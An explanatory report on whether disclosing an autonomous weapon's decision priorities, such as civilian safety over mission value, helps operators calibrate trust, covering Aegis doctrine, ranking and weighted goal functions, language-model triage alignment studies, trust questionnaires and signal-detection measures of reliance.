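# Operator trust in autonomous military systems that disclose their decision priorities

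## What does it mean to trust an autonomous weapon, and what can it disclose?

Armed forces now use software that picks out targets, plans routes and, in some weapons, decides when to strike. Operators have to judge how far to rely on these systems. One way to help them is to disclose a system's decision priorities, meaning the considerations it weighs and which one comes first when two conflict, for example civilian safety over speed. It is unclear whether knowing these priorities makes operators trust the system more and, more importantly, whether it makes them better at relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

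The Altius 600 and 700, armed drones from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets on their own and hunt as a coordinated swarm. Anduril describes teams of such systems under a single human operator. It has marketed the Altius as having an operator "on the loop", someone who watches and can step in, though in the field the operator apparently does more than that. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person must still make the final call to engage or abort.

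An operator may have to decide whether to approve a proposed strike on a vehicle while several other drones are still searching, with no time to redo the software's work. If the display also states that the drone gives up a strike when civilians may be close by, the operator might well approve more readily. Whether that is wise depends on whether the software really works that way and on how well the drone detects civilians.

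### Weapons, advisers and the loop

US Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. There is no agreed international definition. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the US definition depends on what the operator does, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is. Fairly old weapons can therefore qualify. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, is arguably an example.

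Writers on the subject usually sort weapons by the operator's place in a decision loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon strikes only targets the person has selected or approved, and the Pentagon calls it semi-autonomous. With a person on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while someone watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls such weapons "operator-supervised" and counts them as autonomous. With the person off the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. Russia's V2U, a munition that loiters over an area until it finds a target, reportedly works this way when it loses radio contact.

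These labels describe how a force chooses to use a weapon as much as what the weapon can do, and the Altius shows that the two can differ. US policy does not require a person in the loop. It allows autonomous weapons, most of them only after review by senior officials, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

A decision-support system is software that recommends a target or an action, which a person then accepts or rejects. The distinction between these systems and autonomous weapons is becoming less clear. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, that software able to select targets and direct weapons without a person should count as an autonomous weapon, regardless of what it sends to the target.

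The distinction between advisory systems and autonomous weapons matters for the study of trust because it changes what the operator does. An operator using an adviser makes one choice per recommendation, and a researcher can count how many of those choices were good. An operator supervising on the loop relies on the weapon by not intervening. An operator off the loop decides only whether to launch, and so has to learn about the weapon's priorities before then. Disclosure seems to matter most in this last case, where the operator has the least chance to check it against events.

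### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In everyday speech, trust can mean a feeling, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of depending on someone, and researchers long used the word just as loosely. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed this research and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a recommendation or letting a system run. Attitudes shape intentions, which shape behaviour, but other factors also affect what people do. An operator may trust a drone's targeting but not use it because setting it up takes too long. An overloaded operator may leave it running despite having doubts. A higher score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that anyone will act differently.

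Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, Tate (2021) calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does what it is for, it dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and the people who work with it dependably employ it correctly. Because the third condition depends on the operator, Tate argues that a self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom cannot be trustworthy, however good its software. A weapon that gave its supervisor two seconds to call off a mistaken strike would presumably be untrustworthy for the same reason.

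Not everyone defines trust as Lee and See do, and the definition affects what a system needs to disclose. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a study of military AI from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines trust as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can perform its defined tasks. The system's priorities hardly matter under this definition. They do matter if the definition includes the operator's goals, as Lee and See's does, because a drone that always hits its target may still fail an operator who would rather lose the target than harm the people next to it.

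### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. For the drone, this would include a record of telling tanks from tractors. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, so it would include an account of how the drone compares shapes and heat signatures. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether its present use falls within what they intended. For the drone, this would include their aim of stopping armoured vehicles while sparing the people who live nearby.

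Disclosed priorities bear mainly on purpose as a basis for trust. Between people, this basis involves goodwill and shared values. With a machine, Lee and See write, it frequently depends on whether the operator has learned what the designer intended; an operator who has will tend to trust the machine to achieve it. A statement of priorities conveys that intention. Some priorities also bear on process, where Lee and See place consistent adherence to acceptable principles. A rule such as "never fire with an ambulance in view" concerns both purpose and process, because it conveys the designer's intention and is also a principle the machine can follow consistently.

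Some of the research that Lee and See collected suggests that such a statement could strengthen trust but could also damage it. Trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance, but managers lose trust particularly badly when their actions contradict the intentions they convey. If machines are similar, an operator who knows the drone's priorities might forgive an occasional miss but turn against the drone entirely after one strike that broke its stated rule. Both findings come from relationships between people, so for weapons they are hypotheses.

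Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, expects process and purpose to count for more as systems become more autonomous. An automated system performs fixed actions in a narrow set of circumstances, and a record of reliability may be enough to trust it. An autonomous one exercises something closer to judgement, and the operator then needs some grasp of what it values and prefers. (Whether a machine can have values for anyone to trust is disputed.)

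The grounds for trust also affect one another. An operator who has watched a drone break off ten strikes near villages can make a fair guess at its priorities without reading a statement of them. An experiment on disclosure therefore has to separate what the statement adds from what the operator could have worked out from the drone's behavior.

### When trust is too high or too low

Raising trust is the wrong target for a designer. What Lee and See ask for is calibration, a correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can actually do. Trust above that level is overtrust and leads people to misuse the system; trust below it is distrust and leads them to leave a useful system idle. (Measuring the gap takes some care, and researchers do it in several ways.)

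Lee and See add that trust should be specific, meaning that it should vary across a system's functions and change with its circumstances. A drone might identify vehicles very well in open desert and badly in a town. An operator with a single level of trust in the drone, even one that is right on average, would trust it too little in the desert and too much in the town. Calibrated trust means trust that matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand.

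Automation bias is too much trust in a machine. People follow its wrong advice, or they miss a problem because it raised no alert. In April 2003, a US Patriot air-defence unit in Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile, and investigators partly blamed operators' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", as Konaev and colleagues recount.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an algorithm's advice when following it would have served them better. The nearest military example is an Australian study, cited by Mayer, that found deep-seated scepticism of autonomous weapons among service members. But scepticism is an attitude, and it is well calibrated if the weapon performs badly. It becomes aversion only where the weapon would have done better than the alternative.

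The Patriot case also shows a limit of disclosing priorities. A statement of priorities describes how a system treats the objects it has recognised, but errors often occur in the recognition itself. If the display had truthfully stated that the system put the safety of friendly aircraft above everything else, the pilot would still have died, because the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile. The statement might even have made the crew less inclined to question the alert.

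### Four things a system can disclose

An operator might learn four things about the system from a display or a briefing: its priorities, its reasons for a particular decision, its confidence, and its test record. The table gives a hypothetical example of each for the drone.

| Disclosure | What the operator might read | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | "Abandons a strike if civilians may be in the blast area, even if the target escapes" | Whether the drone can detect civilians |
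| Reasons for one decision | "Proposes this vehicle because its shape and heat match a tank" | How the drone would choose in a different case |
| Confidence | "85 percent likely to be a tank" | Whether a tank in this place is worth the risk of a strike |
| Test record | "Identified 940 of 1,000 vehicles correctly in desert trials" | How the drone does in a town, or against decoys |

All four are called transparency, but they answer different questions, so a good result for one is not evidence for the rest. An 85 percent figure, for example, can be accurate without showing the operator how many bystanders the system would accept. The four also reach the operator at different times. Priorities and test records exist before the mission begins. Reasons and confidence belong to a single decision, and an operator who is off the loop will not see them until it is too late to act on them.

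Experiments show that different kinds of disclosure can have different effects. In a series of studies for the US Department of Defense, participants worked with a simulated robotic mule that accompanied a squad of soldiers on foot. The robot displayed its current goal (such as returning to base), its current priority (such as saving time) and the extra fuel this would use. Konaev and colleagues report that participants understood the robot best when it showed its intent, its logic and the likely outcome, and that information about its uncertainty did not raise trust further. Other research has found that people consider a machine more trustworthy when it gives estimates of uncertainty. Results for one kind of disclosure therefore cannot be assumed to apply to another, or even to the same kind on a different task. Because the mule displayed its priority together with its goal and fuel use,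 it is also hard to attribute any effect to the priority alone.

Test records mainly serve the authorities who decide whether a system may enter service, whom Tate distinguishes from its operators. The authorities need assurance, meaning enough justified confidence to permit the system's use, and test evidence directly supports this. Operators need to rely on the system appropriately, which also takes training, familiarity and a workable interface. In Tate's view, giving people data does not automatically produce the right amount of trust, and the common talk of "building in" trust through design and testing is a mistake.

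Official requirements do not close the gap. The Department of Defense directive requires designers to make a weapon's interface readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the system. The interface must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These interface rules do not mention priorities, though the directive also calls more generally for technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain.

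### Where the evidence comes from

Few experiments have directly studied lethal systems that disclose their priorities. This is partly because nobody can run a controlled trial with live weapons among civilians, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. Konaev and colleagues found in 2021 that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI studied trust directly. Most tried to improve features such as explainability and reliability, on the assumption that trust would follow. Mayer adds that most research on people working with machines has dealt with automated systems, which behave predictably, rather than autonomous ones.

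Researchers therefore work with substitutes. Battlefield triage, where software helps decide which of the wounded to treat first, involves life and death and real conflicts of value, but its purpose is to save people. Simulated targeting advice keeps the lethal setting, but a person accepts or rejects each recommendation, so researchers can learn little from it about a weapon that someone launches and leaves alone. Unmanned vehicles like the robotic mule can display a priority and act on it, but the stakes are usually fuel or time. Surveys of soldiers and officers record what they expect to trust, which may differ from what they would do under fire. Cases from actual service, such as the Patriot's, have the real stakes but no comparison group, and investigators have to reconstruct what the operators believed.

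## How are a military system's priorities written down and shown to its operator?

Engineers must write a system's priorities in a form that software can follow before anyone can test whether operators benefit from knowing them. They have done this, or proposed doing it, in four main ways: as if-then rules, as a strict ranking, as a set of weights, and as a profile of the attributes that the system's decisions should show. The if-then rules come from a naval weapon with decades of service. The weights have been proposed for military systems in general, and the profiles come from research on battlefield triage.

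### Rules that the crew writes

Aegis, the combat system on more than eighty US Navy warships, connects a ship's radar to its weapons. The radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the Navy's fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). In a heavy attack the crew could not assess each target individually, so the computer does part of the assessment.

The Aegis computer follows what the Navy calls doctrine statements, each of which describes a threat and limits what the computer may do about it. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) describes four settings. In Manual, a person carries out each engagement directly. In Semi-Auto, the computer works out how to hit the target and the operator decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the process, but a person must still act before the missile launches. In Auto-Special, the ship fires by itself at any threat that meets the statement's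 conditions, unless someone stops it. Aegis therefore meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon only when Auto-Special is on.

Months before a deployment, a board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis considers the expected missions, the region and the intelligence, and recommends doctrine statements to the captain for approval. The crew tests the statements, including how they overlap. At sea, the captain can activate one statement or a whole package in seconds. Some packages are for when the crew has time to study each contact carefully, and others are for attacks that would overwhelm the crew.

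An operator can work out a priority such as "the ship's survival comes before certainty about the target" from the settings, although no doctrine statement contains such a sentence. In one of Scharre's examples, a crew uses Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which may give less warning. The crew has accepted a higher risk of a mistaken shot in order to respond faster to missiles, and a slower response to aircraft in order to reduce that risk.

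The balance also changes with circumstances. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) explains that the Navy normally runs Aegis with an operator in the loop in peacetime. The paper opens with a fictional attack in the South China Sea, in which supersonic missiles hit a destroyer because its crew cannot react in time in that configuration. An operator therefore needs to know both which statements the ship carries and which are active.

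If-then rules should be the easiest priorities to predict. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Aegis and Patriot run on deterministic code, in which a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. Modern machine learning does not guarantee this. But tracing an outcome afterwards is easier than foreseeing it. The Patriot of 2003 had a handful of operating modes, whereas crews can customise Aegis doctrine almost without limit. Scharre says he had trouble predicting even a Nest thermostat, a far simpler machine. An Aegis crew has written and tested its own rules, which gives it an advantage over a sailor who joins the ship halfway through the deployment.

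The operator would also have to know more than the firing rules. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003), a naval officer's master's thesis, lists three other kinds of doctrine. One automatically sends aircraft an electronic query asking whether they are friendly, one classifies them by features such as altitude, speed and course, and one removes clutter before it reaches the crew's screens. These can affect when the system fires, because a rule about firing at hostile aircraft depends on what counts as hostile.

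The crew in Calfee's simulation adds up points for each clue about an aircraft. The figures model the crew's judgement and are not real Aegis settings. An aircraft flying low towards the ship from hostile territory, with a hostile aircraft radar switched on, scores 530 points on those four clues. At the lowest threat level, this makes it "suspect". At the next level, the threshold for "hostile" drops from 600 points to 500, so the same aircraft becomes "hostile". An operator who knew only the firing rule could not have predicted this reclassification.

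### A strict ranking

A strict ranking states priorities outright. It lists the considerations in order, and the software compares the options on the first one alone. The second consideration matters only if the options tie on the first. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words in the same way, letter by letter. (The designers of the collision-avoidance system on American fighters ranked its requirements too.)

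Suppose a drone has found an enemy vehicle and can strike now or wait. Striking now has a mission value of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a civilian-harm risk of 0.10. Waiting has a mission value of 0.6, because the vehicle may escape, and a risk of 0.02. If the drone strictly ranks avoiding civilian harm above mission value, it waits. It would wait however valuable the vehicle was, so an operator can predict its choice without knowing the mission value.

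This ranking is simple, but it ignores how large a difference in risk is. The drone would also wait if striking carried a risk of 0.021, barely more than the risk of waiting. If returning to base always carries the least risk, the drone never strikes. A designer could soften the ranking by treating all risks below some limit as equally acceptable. The drone would still wait if the limit were 0.05, because striking exceeds it, but at 0.15 both options are acceptable and the drone strikes because that has the higher mission value. "Civilians first" describes both versions, so the operator needs to know the limit as well as the order of priorities.

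### Weights

Most designers of such software would presumably want a more valuable target to justify more risk, up to a point. A weighted objective function does this by combining value and risk into one score. For the drone, the score could be mission value minus *w* times civilian-harm risk, where *w* is the weight on harm. The drone picks the option with the higher score.

| Rule | Score for striking | Score for waiting | Choice |
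|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 2 | 0.9 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.6 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.56 | Strike |
| *w* = 3.75 | 0.525 | 0.525 | Tie |
| *w* = 5 | 0.9 − 5 × 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.6 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.50 | Wait |
| Strict ranking, civilians first | No score | No score | Wait |

Striking adds 0.3 of mission value and 0.08 of risk, so the drone strikes when *w* is below 0.3 / 0.08 = 3.75 and waits when *w* is above it.

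If the display reads "Civilian safety matters most", the sentence is true of both the drone with *w* = 5 and the one with the strict ranking. It is arguably true even of the drone with *w* = 2, which counts a unit of harm twice as much as a unit of mission value. Yet the drone with *w* = 2 strikes, while the other two wait. An operator who has only this sentence cannot tell which drone it describes or predict what that drone will do.

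Even the weight is of little use to an operator who doesn't know the scale. If the engineers record risk to civilians as 10 and 2 percent instead of 0.10 and 0.02, they must change its weight from 5 to 0.05 to keep the drone's behavior the same. An operator who compares 0.05 with the weight of 1 on mission value would then think that the drone gives almost no importance to civilians.

In *Governing ethical and effective behaviour of intelligent systems*, Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO proposed weights of this kind for military systems in general. They call the weighted formula a goal function and divide the work of writing it. The legislature sets the ethical and legal goals, including the laws of war. For a particular mission, the government and military authorities set the strategic goals and the rules of engagement. The commander then writes a mission goal function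 that complies with all of these and gives each goal a weight. The system estimates the present situation, predicts what each possible action would change, and selects the course of action with the best result.

They prefer this to a purely rule-based system because nobody can write a rule for every situation, and because rules sometimes conflict in ways that only a trade-off can settle. They also want to separate a system's goals from the software that pursues them, because otherwise the manufacturer's programmers end up setting the objectives. A separate goal function would let a legislature set the ethical part and outsiders inspect it.

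The results of an action are often uncertain, so a goal function needs a way to deal with that. Elands and colleagues mention two. The system can maximise the average outcome, or it can choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The difference matters to an operator because two drones with the same weights can act differently. Suppose the drone's risk of 0.10 is an average. Four times in five the street is empty and a strike would harm nobody, but one time in five it is busy and the risk is 0.5. With *w* = 2, the average score for striking is still 0.70, so a drone that maximises the average strikes. In the worst case, striking scores 0.9 − 2 × 0.5, or −0.10. If waiting scores 0.56 either way, a drone that guards against the worst case waits.

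The TNO proposal also allows "red lines", rules of engagement that the engineers hard-code so that no weight can override them. With a red line at a risk of 0.08, the drone with *w* = 2 would wait even though striking scores higher. Elands and colleagues accept that red lines may lead to worse results as measured by the goal function. They expect red lines to make people trust the system more and understand its behaviour faster, which is plausible but needs testing.

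Before the mission, the commander in this scheme can ask what the goal function would lead to in hypothetical scenarios. The system explains its chosen plan before carrying it out, and the commander can approve or veto it. But anyone who intervenes against the plan becomes accountable for disregarding limits that higher authorities set, and may have to justify the decision to judicial authorities. This could make commanders reluctant to overrule a bad plan, and explaining the plan to them would then be much less useful.

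### A profile of attributes

The last approach is to describe the kind of decision-maker the system should resemble. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, took this approach in its In the Moment programme, which deals with decisions on which experts disagree. One of the programme's questions is whether people trust a system that decides as they would.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 written triage scenarios built around six attributes. Each scenario offers choices that express a high or low level of an attribute. Protocol focus means tending to stick to the rules even when this wastes time or effort. Fairness means valuing nobody more for their group, identity or past actions. Risk aversion means preferring predictable outcomes, and continuing care means preferring to stay with the current patient. Moral desert means favouring patients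 who have behaved well. Utilitarianism means trying to save the most people.

The researchers first described an attribute in the language model's instructions and asked it to choose. They then sampled the model five times with instructions for a high level of the attribute and five times with instructions for a low level. When the target was high, each answer from the first set counted for the choice it selected, and each answer from the second set counted against it. The best model, a version of Llama 2, matched high targets 83 percent of the time and low targets 86 percent. With no target in its instructions, it had matched each about half the time, partly because a model that ignores the target and picks the high option necessarily misses the low one. Another model, Falcon, matched targets no more than half the time even with the full method.

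In a later method, the language model scores the options and a formula chooses between them. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a target profile, a list of attributes with a desired level from 0 to 1 for each. For every attribute, the language model receives its definition, the scenario, all the options and five similar examples with scores. The model writes out its reasoning and then scores how strongly each option expresses the attribute. In the fuller version, the researchers repeat this five times and average the scores. The formula then picks the option whose scores are nearest the target by Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between score and target on each attribute.

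The drone's target might be 0.5 for mission focus and 0.8 for civilian protection. If the model scores striking at 0.9 and 0.3 on these attributes, striking differs from the target by 0.4 and 0.5, a distance of about 0.64. If it scores waiting at 0.4 and 0.9, waiting differs by 0.1 on each, a distance of about 0.14, so the drone waits.

A profile like this can mislead someone who reads it as a list of priorities. The formula selects the option closest to the target levels, so scoring above a target can count against an option. If two options were equal on mission focus, a drone with a target of 0.8 for civilian protection would choose one that scored 0.8 over one that scored 1.0. The formula also weights equal gaps equally, whatever the attribute, so the profile shows the desired level of each attribute but not its importance. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

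Some attributes also conflict by definition. Moral desert means rewarding people for their past conduct, which a system following fairness must ignore. An operator who read that a triage system was high on both would not know which one takes priority.

Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and on chatbot replies, not on triage. With small language models, the method picked the right option 55 to 56 percent of the time, averaged over every possible profile. A larger model, tried on a sample of profiles, reached 59 percent on the moral questions and 68 percent on the chatbot replies. Each chatbot question had two replies, so guessing would be right about half the time. Matching several attributes at once is evidently much harder than matching one.

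The triage results are better, though uneven. In *ALIGN*, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) reused Hu and colleagues' scenarios. Models with the attribute in their instructions matched the target 66 to 75 percent of the time. Two versions of Kaleido, a model that rates how far an option supports or opposes a given value, reached 81 and 83 percent. But both versions scored 100 percent on protocol focus and only 50 percent on fairness, so an operator who relied on the label "high fairness" would have predicted those choices no better than chance. The figures for single attributes are rough because the data set has only three scenarios for protocol focus and six for fairness.

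The scenario writers also deliberately made the link between choices and attributes obvious, and it is less clear with real casualties. However, all these language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Size alone did not help much on triage. A model with 70 billion parameters matched the target 74 percent of the time, and one with 7 billion matched it 75 percent of the time.

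### What the operator could see

An operator can hardly read a goal function or a stack of doctrine statements during a mission, so the display has to select what to show. A ranking is the obvious choice. If the software applies a strict ranking, the operator can predict how it will resolve every conflict between the listed items, given reasonable estimates of the facts. But a designer may use a ranking to summarise weights. An operator who read "1. Civilian safety, 2. Mission" on the drone with *w* = 2 would expect it to wait, but it would strike, so the operator would have been better off without the display.

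Showing the weights avoids this problem but leaves the operator to do the arithmetic. A display could do the arithmetic and show where the decision would change. In the example, the drone with *w* = 5 waits, but it would strike if the risk of striking fell below 0.08. The screen could therefore read "Waiting. Would strike if the risk to civilians were below 8 percent." An operator who suspects that the drone has mistaken empty market stalls for a crowd can see at once how much the mistake matters. However, the message covers only this decision. To anticipate others, the operator would have to try out different cases beforehand, as the TNO proposal lets a commander do.

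An operator can infer the weight from sample decisions. If the drone strikes in the original example, *w* must be below 3.75. In a second case, striking might have a value of 0.8 and a risk of 0.15, while waiting has 0.5 and 0.05. The flip point there is 3, so if the drone waits, *w* must be above 3. The operator then knows that *w* is between 3 and 3.75 and can predict any case whose flip point lies outside that range. Easy cases reveal almost nothing about *w*, because drones with very different weights handle them in the same way. Training that shows only sensible, uncontroversial decisions may therefore make operators more confident without helping them predict the hard ones.

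The tool that Ravichandran and colleagues built shows sample decisions side by side. In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief has the worse injuries. The model without a target treats the thief first for that reason. The model with a high target for moral desert treats the other person first, and its justification refers to that person's greater "moral merit". The comparison shows a user which way moral desert pushes the decision, but not how badly hurt the thief would have to be before the second model treated him first.

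A system's justification may be a good argument for its choice without describing how it reached that choice. In Hu and colleagues' method, the choice comes from a vote over ten samples, and the justification is picked at random from the samples that agree with the result. The scores in Adams and colleagues' method reveal more about how the system decided, because the formula uses them to choose. An operator who saw the scores could recompute the decision by hand, although the scores still come from a language model.

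A warning about conflicting priorities shows the operator which decisions deserve attention, but doesn't predict what the drone will choose. The drone could raise one whenever the option with the highest mission value is not also the safest for civilians. In the example, it would do so whatever weight it gave to civilian harm. In a town, however, almost every strike would set off the warning, and operators would probably learn to ignore it. A designer could limit the warning to options with close scores, but then a drone that gave very little weight to civilian harm would seldom raise one.

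Software can find some conflicts before a mission starts. A project at the Naval Postgraduate School uses formal logic to check that the goals and constraints in a robot's orders are unambiguous and do not contradict one another. Such a check might catch an order to search an area that another order forbids the robot to enter. It would not catch the drone's dilemma, where the orders are consistent but the two options serve different goals well.

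An operator who is off the loop can use only the information available before launch. *Meaningful human command* (2023) explores "advance control directives", instructions that commanders would write before they deploy an autonomous system. A commander who writes such a directive knows what it says, much as an Aegis crew knows its own doctrine. To predict how the weapon will act on the directive, the commander also needs the weights or ranking of the weapon's priorities, some rehearsal on hard cases, and a weapon that reliably follows its instructions.

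## How is trust calibration measured?

Researchers test whether a statement of priorities helps by comparing operators who have seen it with operators who have not. They can compare the two groups' opinions of the system, usually collected by questionnaire, or how the groups use it. Questionnaires are cheap and quick, but only behaviour can show whether operators rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

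### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "The system has integrity". Others express suspicion, such as "The system behaves in an underhanded manner", and researchers reverse these ratings before averaging all twelve.

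The scale became popular long before anyone tested it thoroughly. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database (2025), a collection of questionnaires hosted by George Mason University, found that the original paper met 6 of their 13 guidelines for developing a scale. That paper reported no test of reliability or validity. Jian and colleagues tested single words and then turned them into statements, but it is unclear whether they tested the statements. *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that operators trust a system, although a difference between two groups who answered the same questions may still reflect a real difference in trust.

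*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) gave the scale its fullest test. In the first two of its four studies, 540 people read short descriptions of systems such as a self-driving car or a virtual assistant. The first study varied the system's performance, and the second varied its integrity. In every comparison, people rated the better version much higher. Statistical models that included the trust score explained more than 70 percent of the variation in people's stated intention to use the system, but nobody in these studies actually used one. The researchers also cut the scale to three statements (confidence, reliability and "I can trust"), which a soldier could answer several times during an exercise.

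The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, built the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) for defence use. Four of its nine statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and the other five concern performance, such as "The system performs the way it should". *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) reports that initial validation showed TOAST can detect differences in trust among military-affiliated operators.

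Disclosure could raise an operator's total TOAST score without raising trust, because some of the items measure understanding. An operator who has just read that a drone puts civilians first will presumably agree more strongly with "I understand what the system should do", whether or not the drone works that way. Researchers who use TOAST to study disclosure therefore need to report the understanding items separately from the rest. They will also learn little about the operator's view of the drone's values, because the nearest item is "The system helps me achieve my goals".

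Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust includes direct ratings of a robot's values. People rate the robot on words such as "skilled" and "principled", or choose "Does Not Fit" if a word makes no sense for a machine. The first version had sixteen items in four groups. The reliable and capable groups make up capacity trust, and the ethical and sincere groups make up moral trust. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes the second version, which has twenty items and adds benevolence. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used this version, lists "kind" and "has goodwill" among the benevolence items.

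Ullman and Malle, in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), tested the first version of their trust questionnaire on 759 people. Each person read about a robot, such as one that picks out airport travellers for pat-downs, and rated it on words such as "reliable" and "ethical". They then learned that the robot had changed and rated it again. In one case it now disregarded the airport's procedures, and in another it completed its task 4 times in 10 instead of 7. Ratings shifted strongly after such changes, but "reliable" and "capable" rose and fell together, as did "ethical" and "sincere". The results therefore supported only two kinds of trust, which were themselves fairly similar.

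Moral trust in a physical robot can perhaps change independently of capacity trust. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell after the robot violated people's trust, while performance trust did not change significantly. This is weak evidence, because technical problems left usable data from only 14 participants and the change in performance trust narrowly missed significance. If the distinction holds for weapons, a statement of priorities should mainly affect moral trust. If capacity trust also rose, operators might be wrongly inferring from the system's stated priorities that it is accurate.

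A scale that works on written stories may also fail when people deal with real robots, as *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) points out. US Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that general questions miss what is particular about trusting a weapon in battle, and that most of the validation data came from civilians or from young service members with little operational experience.

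Researchers wrote their own questionnaire with help from experienced soldiers at West Point. It asks soldiers to choose between AI and a fellow soldier, or "battle buddy", and to explain their choice. The questions concern actions that could get people killed, such as staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, giving covering fire, guarding a flank and carrying out kill orders without micromanagement. Some use a scale from 1 to 5, some are true or false, and some ask for a short written answer.

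The Army instrument is not yet validated. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike, and found four factors. The first concerned following the mission plan and working properly, the second negligence or danger, and the third how the device compares with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but ran in the opposite direction to what a trust measure should show. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because a few questions were confusing or asked two things at once. The data came from 67 participants across three events, a small sample for factor analysis.

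In *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, Lee (2025) reports a pilot study in which tying questions to a particular task made the answers easier to interpret, although some participants appeared to have copied and pasted theirs.

Even a well-validated trust questionnaire doesn't show whether an operator's trust is calibrated. A score of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular error rate, so nobody can say whether it is the right score for a drone that is correct 80 percent of the time. Researchers can check whether scores rise and fall with the system's performance, which is useful but falls well short of measuring calibration.

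### Counting right and wrong decisions

Researchers can compare an operator's behaviour directly with the system's performance. Suppose the drone from the earlier examples recommends 100 strikes, and a later review finds that 80 were right and 20 were wrong. The table shows what an operator might do without a display of the drone's priorities, with that display, and with a different display that only makes the operator more wary. All figures are invented.

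| | No display | Priorities display | Display that only causes wariness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Total accepted | 88 | 76 | 70 |
| Correct outcomes | 84 | 88 | 78 |
| Sensitivity (d-prime) | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Correct outcomes are right recommendations accepted plus wrong ones rejected. With the priorities display, the operator accepts 12 fewer recommendations, approving eight fewer mistaken strikes and missing only four more proper targets. Lower acceptance here means better calibration, but a researcher who measured only acceptance would conclude that the display had damaged trust. Lower acceptance doesn't always mean better calibration, since in the last column acceptance falls further and the results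 get worse.

Signal detection theory separates these two cases. Psychologists use it to describe how well people tell a signal from noise, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. For advice, the hit rate *H* is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is

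d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Without the display, *H* is 76/80, or 0.95, and *F* is 12/20, or 0.60. This gives 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. With the display, *H* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.20, which gives 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. An operator who accepted right and wrong advice equally often would score zero.

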